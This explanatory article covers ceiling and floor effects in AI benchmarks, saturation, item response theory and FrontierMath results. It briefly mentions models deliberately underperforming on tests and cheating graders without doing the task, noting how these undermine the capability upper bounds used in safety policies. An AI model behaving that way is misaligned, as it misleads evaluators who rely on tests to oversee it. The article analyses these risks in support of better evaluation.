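# Ceiling effects in evaluations of AI systems that improve faster than expected

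## Background: test ceilings, trajectories and upper bounds

A ceiling effect is the loss of information that occurs when people or systems score at or near the maximum on a test. Psychologists have known about it for at least a century. It now matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because developers, governments and forecasters judge AI systems largely by tests, and the systems have been outgrowing those tests quickly.

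AI systems are usually tested with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks, called items, with a protocol for running and grading them. An item might be a multiple-choice chemistry question or a software bug that the system has to fix. The score is usually the percentage of items the system gets right, so it ranges from 0 to 100%. In practice the ceiling can be slightly below 100%, because a benchmark may contain wrong answer keys or graders that reject correct work.

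Schools encountered ceiling effects long before AI researchers did. The Belin-Blank Center's *Academic Talent Search*, a University of Iowa page on testing gifted pupils, describes children who get everything or almost everything right on tests for their own age. From these scores, teachers can tell that the children have probably mastered the year's curriculum, but not how far beyond it they could go. The remedy is a test written for older pupils. According to Warne (2012), the psychologist Lewis Terman reasoned the same way in 1926. Terman gave an eighth-grade achievement test, meant for pupils of about thirteen, to 100 high-IQ children whose average age was under ten. He wrote that gifted eighth-graders would not have served his purpose because their scores "would too often be close to or actually at the maximum".

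A test's ceiling starts to distort results before anyone reaches the maximum score. In *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children*, mathematically gifted children averaged 16.6 on an arithmetic subtest with a maximum of 19. Their scores had so little room to vary that the subtest's correlations with other subtests were probably underestimated. A ceiling also lowers averages. When *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* recoded all simulated scores above 33 as 33, the mean was too low, while the median was less affected. Questionnaire designers often use a rule of thumb, which *The General Hopelessness Scale* applies, that a ceiling effect exists if at least 15% of respondents get the highest possible score. The arithmetic subtest might well show no ceiling effect under this rule, so the rule can miss a good deal of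 distortion.

A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. An IQ test for adults gives nearly all preschool children the lowest score, so it cannot distinguish between their abilities. A very hard benchmark built to avoid a ceiling effect risks a floor effect, because a test on which every current system scores zero cannot show progress either. A useful test needs headroom, meaning items that the best current system fails but a somewhat better one would pass.

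### Saturation, stagnation and a real halt

When the leading systems all have nearly the same score on a benchmark, the tie can mean several things. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if it meets two conditions: its top systems are statistically indistinguishable, and their scores approach its ceiling. To check for a tie they compare the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the error one would expect from a test of n items. The systems count as tied if

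s₁ − s₅ ≤ 1.96 × √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/n + s₅(1 − s₅)/n ].

On a benchmark of 400 items, systems scoring 95% and 92% would tie, because the 3-point gap between them is smaller than the right-hand side, which is about 3.4 percentage points. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items instead of n so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison, which also makes ties more likely. Using an index based on the same comparison, they rated nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly saturated.

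Stagnation occurs when the top systems score about the same but remain below the test's ceiling. If the five best systems all score around 30%, for example, a later system could still score 60%. In slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as a case where such a tie ended after an advance in how systems worked.

Telling saturation from stagnation is harder than the definitions suggest. Good estimates of a benchmark's true ceiling are rare, so Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score yet observed instead. Their index therefore measures how close the leading models' scores are to each other, and it is high whether those models tie at 30% or at 95%. Telling saturation from stagnation also requires looking at how high the scores are.

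Progress may also have really stopped, so that the systems tie because they are equally able. Their scores would look the same as those on a saturated benchmark. Terman's method of retesting with harder items can distinguish the two cases. The scores will spread out if the old test was hiding differences and stay level if progress has stopped, provided the new test is not so hard that every system scores near the bottom.

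Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark's items are sound and cover the task well, scores near the ceiling may simply mean that AI systems can now do the task. But systems with equal scores near the ceiling may still differ in ability, and a system can keep improving after its score stops rising.

### Trajectories and departures from them

Most forecasts of AI progress rely on a trajectory, a curve fitted to the measured capability of past systems over time or training compute. Forecasters extend the curve to estimate when systems will reach a given level of capability, or what level they will reach. A departure is a break from the trajectory, either a jump in level or a change in the rate of growth.

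The research group AI Impacts, which studies the likely course of AI development, measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and now a new machine reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The group's *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* identifies a jump in computer chess in 2007 worth a bit over five years. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 technological trends, from ship sizes to explosives, and found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of them. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this share is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that many people treat as the start of modern AI,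 was not a jump of more than ten years compared with the competition results of the two preceding years, though two years is a short baseline.

When AI progress speeds up, scores climb more steeply over time but don't suddenly jump. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a capability index that gives each model one score, estimated jointly from many benchmarks of differing difficulty. Epoch estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The shift roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch warns that its pre-2023 figures are very uncertain. It has also compared several candidate curves on four measures of capability. On three of them it found strong evidence of a speed-up, with two separate straight lines predicting the data better than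 one.

Sudden jumps in progress and changes in its rate often occur together. In 1987, a new ceramic material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by what AI Impacts counts as 140 years of progress. From about then, the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41.

Statisticians separate the two with a segmented regression, which *The performance of interrupted time series designs* sets out in a study of learning losses during the COVID-19 school closures:

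Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX + ε.

Here Y is the measured outcome, T is time counted from the break, X is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and ε is random error. β₁ is the slope before the break, β₂ is the jump at the break, and β₃ is the change in slope after it. Estimating β₃ requires at least two measurements after the break, because a single point doesn't determine a slope.

When a new AI system scores higher than expected, nobody can tell from that score alone, on the day the system appears, whether progress has jumped once or sped up. Suppose a measure has been rising by 8 points a year and stands at zero, and a year later a new system reaches 16. The following year's best system will reach 24 if this was a one-time jump and the old rate resumes, or 32 if the rate has doubled. But if the test has a ceiling at 18, the score will be 18 in either case, which will look like a slowdown.

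### Three causes of a low reading

A fast-improving system can look weaker than it is because the test has too few hard items. This is the ceiling effect in the strict sense, and adding harder items fixes it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, lists saturation as one reason benchmarks underestimate systems. It also lists tests that are not comprehensive enough and capabilities that depend on a complicated set-up, such as realistic programming.

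Another cause is a fixed estimation rule that evaluators fitted to earlier systems. Such a rule is a procedure, set in advance, for turning observations into an estimate or a forecast, such as a trend line or a checklist. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) contains an unusually clean example. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions to easy items and converted its judgments into estimates of ability, using models from the previous six months for reference. They then checked the estimates against results on harder items, using item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together.

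For mathematics in early 2025, the reference models all predated reasoning models. The method's mean squared error was 0.24 on three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 on five reasoning models, whose ability it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale. Withholding the models' written reasoning from the judge cut the error on reasoning models to 3.37, but that drop could be chance. The judge saw only solutions to easy items for all eight models, so a shortage of hard items cannot by itself explain the difference between the two groups. Elsewhere in the study, the judge's error did not grow as the gap in ability between new and old models widened, so the failure seems to have come more from the reasoning models being a new kind of model than from their being stronger. Eight models in one subject are a small sample, but the difference between the two groups is very large.

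The third possibility is that the evaluators did not elicit everything the system could do. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts that evaluators use to draw out a model's abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes techniques such as placing the model inside a program that guides it through repeated rounds of refinement, or having several copies criticise one another's answers. The institute warns that without such techniques, evaluators may significantly underestimate models and what skilled or malicious users could do with them. A set-up that suited last year's systems can therefore hold back this year's. If a new model makes good use of ten hours of computing but the protocol stops it after one, its score will understate its ability. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, acknowledged in its 2024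 guidance that even a careful protocol may underestimate a model, because some easily fixable limitations may not show up as failures that evaluators can spot and correct.

A model may also underperform on purpose. This is a different error because it comes from the model's behavior, and it would remain even if the test, the rule and the elicitation were all up to date.

### Why low readings matter

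Ceiling effects matter more for safety policies than for ranking products, because the safety policies of the leading AI developers rely on upper bounds on a model's abilities. These policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has to put stronger safeguards in place. To release a model without those safeguards, the developer has to argue that the model's ability is below the threshold. A common form of evidence is the rule-out evaluation, in which a model's failure on a test counts as a sign that it lacks a dangerous capability.

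When a model passes every item on a test, its score gives a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. In *What is Above-Grade-Level Testing?*, a piece for parents of gifted children, Rosen imagines ten adults in a room with a four-foot ceiling. All of them have to crouch, so an observer can tell only that each is taller than four feet. Similarly, a model with full marks may be just above the level of the hardest item or far beyond it.

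A model's failure on a test gives an upper bound on its capability only if the evaluators tried hard enough to elicit that capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve in use. That seems right as a statement of purpose, but it is optimistic about what evaluators manage to do, given METR's caveat about its own protocol.

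Of the three causes of a low reading, a ceiling is the easiest to spot, because a score of 100% shows that the test cannot measure any higher ability. An outdated rule or weak elicitation can produce a middling score that looks like a valid upper bound but is too low.

### Tests can also read too high

Tests can also overestimate AI systems. If a developer trains a model on the contents of a benchmark, even by accident, the score partly measures memory. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* names this as the standard way in which benchmarks overestimate. A system can also cheat, for instance by satisfying the automatic grader without doing the task. And benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, so a system that does well on them may do much worse in an office with vague requests and half-documented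 software.

The same test can contain some errors that lower scores and others that raise them, and it takes evidence to determine which are larger in a given case. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings of both kinds in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of software repairs. Many of the items that models often failed had graders that rejected working solutions, which lowered scores. Scores also increasingly reflected the models' exposure in training to the software projects the items came from, which raised them.

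Three questions remain. Do evaluations underestimate systems that improve much faster than their predecessors, and if so, by how much? When do forecasters override a fixed estimation rule by deliberately replacing or adjusting its estimate, and does this improve their forecasts? Which test designs leave more room below the maximum score?

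## Measurement theory: how a bounded score distorts growth

A percentage score gives every item the same weight. A system that goes from 40 to 50% and one that goes from 89 to 99% have both gained ten correct answers per hundred, but the second has probably improved much more, because it now solves nearly all the items it used to fail. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations, can show how much more. It puts test-takers and items on the same scale and models each test-taker's chance of getting each item right.

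### How a ceiling flattens steady progress

In the simplest version, each test-taker has a single number for ability and each item has a single number for difficulty. The probability P of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty answers the item correctly half the time. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 95% when it is three units above. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every item by about 2.7.

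If a model is nearly certain to solve an item, watching it do so teaches evaluators almost nothing. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, gives the standard measure of how much an answer reveals. An item's information is P(1 − P), which peaks at 0.25 when P is one half. The information of a whole test is the sum over its items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

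SE = 1 / √[ Σ P(1 − P) ].

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 20 at each of the difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and four successive models have abilities of 1, 3, 5 and 7.

| Ability | Expected score out of 100 | Test information | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 15.9 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 91 | 7.4 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 98.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

Each model's ability is two units higher than the one before. The step from 1 to 3 adds 24 points to the expected score, the step from 3 to 5 adds fewer than 8, and the step from 5 to 7 adds little more than 1. A chart of the scores would make this steady progress look as if it were levelling off.

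In this model, the slope of the expected score against ability equals the test information, so the ability estimate loses precision as the curve flattens. Around a score of 67, one more correct answer raises the estimate by about 0.06 units, while going from 98 to 99 correct raises it by about 0.7. Partchev points out that a perfect score gives an infinite estimate, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely.

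Error bars on the score hide this. From one such test to the next, the score would vary by about 4 points for the model at ability 1, but by only 1.2 points for the model at ability 5. A leaderboard score of 98.5 ± 1.2 therefore looks more precise than one of 67 ± 4, though it measures ability less than a third as precisely. Cutting off simulated scores at a ceiling, as *Adult Lifespan Cognitive Variability in the Cross-Sectional Cam-CAN Cohort* did, distorts the variance twice, because the variance depends on a mean that the cut-off has already shifted.

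Suppose the third model has an ability of 9 instead of the 5 expected from the trend. Its expected score is 99.97 instead of 98.5, a difference of about one and a half items. Even full marks would be weak evidence of a leap, because a model exactly on trend would get them about 22% of the time. Full marks would support a lower bound on ability of about 4.3, since models below that level would get them less than 5% of the time.

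Adding harder items helps much more than adding more items like the existing ones. Twenty new items at difficulty 5 would cut the standard error at ability 5 from 0.83 to 0.39. Getting the same precision from the existing mix would take about 340 more items.

Patients often reach the top of a scale as they recover, so medical statisticians have studied how ceilings affect estimates of change. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects* simulated well-being before and after joint surgery. Even when surgery helped patients equally regardless of body mass, an artificial ceiling compressed the measured gains of those who started near the top. Because body mass was related to well-being before surgery, standard methods gave badly biased estimates of how the benefit varied with body mass. A multilevel Tobit model, which treats a score at the ceiling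 as "at least this high" and here used three measurements per patient, recovered the true relationship. But the model infers the distribution above the ceiling from the scores below it, so it would probably help least with an AI system that had departed from the earlier pattern.

A ceiling can also create a pattern in scores that doesn't exist in the underlying ability. Stroke researchers have proposed that patients regain a roughly fixed share of the function they have lost. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes a simulation by Hope and colleagues in which every patient gained 33 points on an arm-movement scale with a maximum of 66. The capped scores still showed the proportional pattern, even after the researchers randomly shuffled the outcomes. Forecasters who fit a curve of diminishing gains to benchmark scores risk the same error, because the gains may be shrinking only because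 of the benchmark's ceiling.

### How a floor makes steady progress look sudden

Near the bottom of a scale, a test score can barely rise as a system improves, and then rise sharply. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its steps are correct, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of a correct answer is then p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Share of answers correct |
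|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per step, p, from 0.60 to 0.80 adds about 10 points to the score on a ten-step task. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99, a slightly smaller gain in accuracy, adds about 80. Anyone who saw only the final answers would conclude that the ability was almost absent and then suddenly appeared. This arithmetic assumes that the model never corrects its mistakes. A model that checks its work can score higher than p¹⁰, and learning to check could itself raise the score.

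Some real tests follow this pattern. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) plotted the scores of 19 models against their training computation. Scores stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and then rose sharply. The researchers fitted a regression to the weaker models, leaving out the five best, and it predicted the larger models' accuracy well at every reasoning step except the last. In one part of the test that last step was a simple division, which should not have been the hard part. The researchers concluded that errors had probably accumulated along the chain. Their result fits the arithmetic of p¹⁰, though a regression with five held-out models doesn't exclude other explanations.

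### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had been arguing about such jumps since *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to them. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and they inferred that simply extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict it. The typical evidence was a curve of performance against scale, on which models scored no better than chance up to a certain size, then far better. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such abilities include multi-step reasoning, specialised coding tasks and translation from a few examples in the prompt.

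Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that these jumps might come from the choice of metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes their argument as partly mathematical and partly empirical. Even if the probability of a correct step rises smoothly, an all-or-nothing metric can show a sudden jump. When they replotted results with continuous metrics such as cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a model gives the right answer less probability, most of the curves became smooth. Schaeffer and his colleagues allowed that some discontinuities could be real.

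The two positions are less opposed than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a quantity underlying the score was often improving smoothly, but that doesn't help a forecaster who has only the score, and it doesn't change the consequences when a system begins to finish ten-step tasks it used to fail. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that jumps under a binary metric but rises smoothly under a finer one should still be called emergent. Whatever the answer, forecasters need to find the smooth quantity early, in models that still score near zero.

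The main empirical reply was *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which tested checkpoints, copies of models saved partway through training, on two large multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability they gave to the correct choice, and by the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. All three measures improved abruptly once the training loss, the model's error in predicting text, fell below a threshold, so changing the metric did not remove the jump.

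This is good evidence against the claim that continuous metrics always show smooth improvement. It is weaker evidence that the model made no progress before the threshold, because continuous metrics have floors too. On a four-option question, a model that knows nothing useful gives the right answer a probability of about 25%. That probability can stay flat while the model acquires skills it will need later. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports abrupt changes that appeared together in several continuous measures of small models, including word length and vocabulary. A badly chosen scoring rule can't easily explain these changes.

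Luck in training may account for part of the disagreement. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models with the same data and settings but different random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting values. As models grew, performance jumped suddenly for some seeds and rose linearly for others. The researchers propose that the chance of learning a skill rises continuously with size, while any single model mostly either learns it or doesn't. If so, the jump in a single series of models is real and will remain under a continuous metric, but the underlying trend is gradual. Training many copies of a large model costs too much, so the researchers used toy models and language models with some parameters reset.

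*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness in Pythia, a family of small open language models, with ten seeds at each size. In one task, the prompt counted up to 9, then counted again up to 8, and the model had to supply the 9. At smaller sizes, models from some seeds never learned this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters all ten did, though at different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Developers usually train only one model at their largest size, so an unknown part of any trajectory drawn through single models is due to luck.

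*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, argues that metric choice or a mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, but that some reflect real transitions. The evidence supports this view but doesn't settle how many jumps belong in each group, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts still disagree about how unpredictable the leaps are. One of the report's examples is hard to blame on the metric. Models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. This jump came from a change in elicitation, so a curve of performance against model size would not have shown it.

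### Attempts to predict the jumps

Recent work has tried to forecast jumps instead of arguing about their shape. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which Schaeffer and Koyejo co-wrote, would be a natural next step for researchers who consider the jumps a mirage.

The method first estimates each model's ability with item response theory. Across 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks, ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The formula for P then converts a forecast of ability into a forecast for each question. P for a hard question stays near zero until ability approaches the question's difficulty and then rises steeply, so the method can predict a jump in performance from smooth growth in ability. After a one-time calibration, 50 questions per benchmark were enough for reliable estimates. But the forecast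 relies on a fixed line, which a new training method could shift.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside networks for early signs of induction, which here means continuing a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. A simpler circuit, which attends to the previous word or symbol, forms first. Howe trained 30 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with identical settings and different seeds. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and runs that formed the simpler circuit earlier tended to develop induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

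Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on new configurations, predicting a 300-step window for the jump in each run. The jump fell within the window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and sparser repetition, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule failed in a language where the simpler circuit was useful for its own sake, raising a false alarm in all 10 runs that could never learn induction. A stricter rule, which also required early signs in the model's behaviour, raised none. The original rule also failed when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, two ordinary training settings, because either change more than doubled the 975-step gap between the warning and the jump. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a proportion, placing the warning at about 84% of the time to the jump, and this held in 5 of 5 new runs.

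An earlier part of the study is directly relevant to rules fitted to past systems. Howe examined 466 runs of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples abruptly learns to generalise. The forecasting method that best avoided false alarms on ordinary runs gave a median warning of 10,400 steps. It failed when Howe changed the training procedure, because the change disrupted the same features that had prevented false alarms on familiar runs.

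These results show that researchers can predict some jumps in small models when they already know which circuit to watch. Howe is the sole author, and nobody has shown that the method works for a frontier model whose next abilities are unknown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make such jumps easier to forecast.

### Whether "sudden" means anything without a unit of ability

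A more basic objection is that benchmark scores may only rank models. A model that scores higher on the same items is probably better, but the score doesn't show by how much. Calling progress sudden or steady requires comparing the sizes of improvements, and that takes an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts.

Item response theory seems to supply the missing distances, but it partly assumes them. Replace each ability and each difficulty by its exponential, and call the results A and D. The formula becomes

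P = A / (A + D).

The exponential scale gives the same probability of success as the original for every model on every item, so no test result could favour one scale over the other. Yet abilities of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on the original scale become roughly 2.7, 20, 148 and 1,097, which turns steady progress into exponential growth. The gains in the 100-item example are equal only in the sense that each multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 7.4. Even a perfect measure of how well models answer mathematics questions would not necessarily measure mathematical ability.

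The ceiling effect remains despite the objection, because models with abilities of 5 and 9 get nearly the same score on the 100 items however their abilities are labelled. Changing the scale doesn't eliminate large jumps either. In the example of AI Impacts' method, where a record rises from 600 units to 800, the jump shrinks from 95 years of progress to about 81, which is still very large, if one assumes growth by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount.

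Claims about acceleration depend more on the choice of scale. Any single rising series becomes a straight line on some scale, and the speed-up in Epoch AI's capability index depends on how the index assumes scores relate to ability. The mix of items also matters, because steady improvement will raise scores faster on newer benchmarks if they separate models more sharply than older ones did. Index builders try to estimate and remove this effect, but their correction also assumes a particular curve relating scores to ability.

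Forecasters can avoid much of the difficulty by predicting dates. If a rule implies that a system will first pass a certain test in 2028 and one passes it in 2026, the predicted date was two years too late, whichever scale is used for the scores. The scale still matters when forecasters extend the trend, because a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. But the choice of scale is then part of the fixed estimation rule, so forecasters can judge it by how accurate the rule's predictions are.

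### Few models, many of them alike

The one-parameter formula in item response theory assumes that all items separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this assumption on 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all eight. They used a two-parameter formula, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a discrimination value *a* for each item, so an item's information becomes *a*²P(1 − P). Within every benchmark, *a* varied by roughly a factor of ten.

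Items with higher discrimination measure well over a narrower range, so they make a ceiling worse for a model whose ability is far above their difficulty. If every item in the 100-item example had a discrimination of 2 instead of 1, the standard error would fall from 0.25 to 0.16 at ability 1 but rise from 0.83 to 2.1 at ability 5.

Estimating these values takes many test-takers. Human examinations often have thousands, whereas AI benchmarks have many items and few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into random halves and picked the 25 items that seemed to discriminate best between models in one half. On one benchmark, AdvBench, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*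 (2026) notes that querying the same model repeatedly can reduce noise but doesn't add independent test-takers.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools in simulations under 18,000 conditions, with item properties and spreads of ability taken from six widely used benchmarks. Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. Methods that did scale could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or their abilities didn't follow a bell curve. One model far ahead of a cluster makes the distribution lopsided, so a large lead may weaken the methods used to measure it.

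The models also resemble one another. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 open models from a public leaderboard, but these included only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of model family and size. The researchers consider this harmless for estimating item properties from so large a sample, though it inflates any statistic that counts models. That seems right for models like those in the sample. But a new kind of model might do well on some "hard" items, much as a transcript judge had trouble with reasoning models when its reference models all predated them.

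Richer data can ease the shortage of models. Truong and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong answers with the probability of a right answer, taken from the model's own output probabilities or from repeated attempts. In simulations with 100 questions, two test-takers were enough to calibrate the items reliably, 30 to 60 times fewer than with right-or-wrong answers. The simulated data followed the assumed formula with very little noise, so calibration with real models will probably require more test-takers.

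No amount of such data can determine the difficulty of an item that every current model fails. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain that the difficulty estimate for such an item drifts towards infinity, and they removed items on which all their models got the same result. Removing such items is sensible for comparing existing models, but those that every model fails could help measure a much stronger successor. Until a model solves such an item, evaluators have to judge its difficulty from other evidence, such as the working time a skilled person needs, which METR uses for its time horizons.

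## The benchmark record: how quickly tests run out of hard questions

Recent models have solved, within months, many items that every earlier model failed. In the broadest study of how often benchmarks stop distinguishing between the leading models, Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated.

To choose the 60, they started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that five large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and reasonably current leaderboards, then added some to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. Twenty-three researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, its size and whether its answers were public. The leaderboard requirement may have lowered the count of saturated benchmarks, because developers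 have little reason to keep running a test that no longer separates their models.

### How the saturation index works

The index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ − s₅, by its standard error, SE:

S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²).

S is 1 when the leaders have identical scores and falls towards 0 as their scores diverge. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means a gap between the leaders of less than about 0.6 standard errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five leaders scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and S was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the leaders were 11.4 points apart and S was 0.22.

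These values depend heavily on how the index treats the size of a test. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, so they treat MATH-500 as if it had about 22 items. If they used all 500, its standard error would fall from 3.4 points to 0.7, and S would fall from 0.92 to about 0.14, which they would label "low". When they made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category out of five, but the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (rank correlation 0.92). The study is therefore better for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for counting how many are saturated.

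The 29 benchmarks also include some whose top models are tied well below the maximum score. LiveBench, whose questions are updated regularly, has an S of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues suggest this is stagnation.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included most of the properties. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. On its own, the age trend was weak enough to be due to chance. The size effect is partly built into the index, because larger tests have smaller standard errors. A benchmark with 16 times as many items gets the same S when the gap between its top models is half as large.

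Several features that people expect to protect a benchmark from saturation made little visible difference. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests, and the comparison is fairly good because the two groups had 31 and 28 benchmarks of similar age. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts, however, were less saturated than others of comparable age.

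Private test sets showed no benefit either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a large benefit. The slides by Akhtar and colleagues go too far in listing private test sets under "myth busting".

A correlational study can't show why older benchmarks are more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues favour cumulative exposure, in which developers keep tuning their models to a familiar test and its questions end up in training data. But models have also become more capable every year, and the writers of older benchmarks were trying to challenge weaker models. Either cause would produce the same correlation, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. To separate the two, researchers could publish a random half of a new benchmark, keep the other half secret, and see whether scores on the halves diverge. The study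 also covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show how long any benchmark took to saturate.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Professional mathematicians wrote the 50 original Tier 4 problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Two are public, and Epoch tests models on the rest. At the launch in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

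GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a score of 19% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* announced 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported the last record on the original problems, 38% by GPT-5.4 Pro. In June 2026 Epoch switched to a corrected set of problems, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

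FrontierMath's Tier 4 reached saturation in under nine months, faster than the benchmark's makers had expected. When GPT-5.4 Pro held the record on the easier tiers with 50%, the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported that the FrontierMath team expected saturation in the next year or two.

Errors in the original problems account for part of the 50-point gap between GPT-5.4 Pro's score and Claude Fable 5's. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so 19 of the original 50 were faulty. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score was 62%, and the 18 problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved were about 60% of the sound ones, well above its reported score of 38%. This is the largest distortion the errors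 could have caused, since models may have received credit for some faulty problems. Scores on the corrected set were higher across the board but the ranking of models was similar, so the errors affected estimates of how good the models were much more than comparisons between them.

FrontierMath had more errors than Epoch AI expected. When Epoch wrote *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* in October 2025, it knew of errors in about 2% of the problems and allowed for errors in 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final count was higher.

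The testing protocol also held models back. Models had increasingly been reaching their token budget, the limit on how much text they can read and write while working on a problem, and in November 2025 Epoch raised it tenfold. A rise in scores around that date could therefore reflect better mathematical ability, the larger budget, or both.

### Real ceilings and leaked questions

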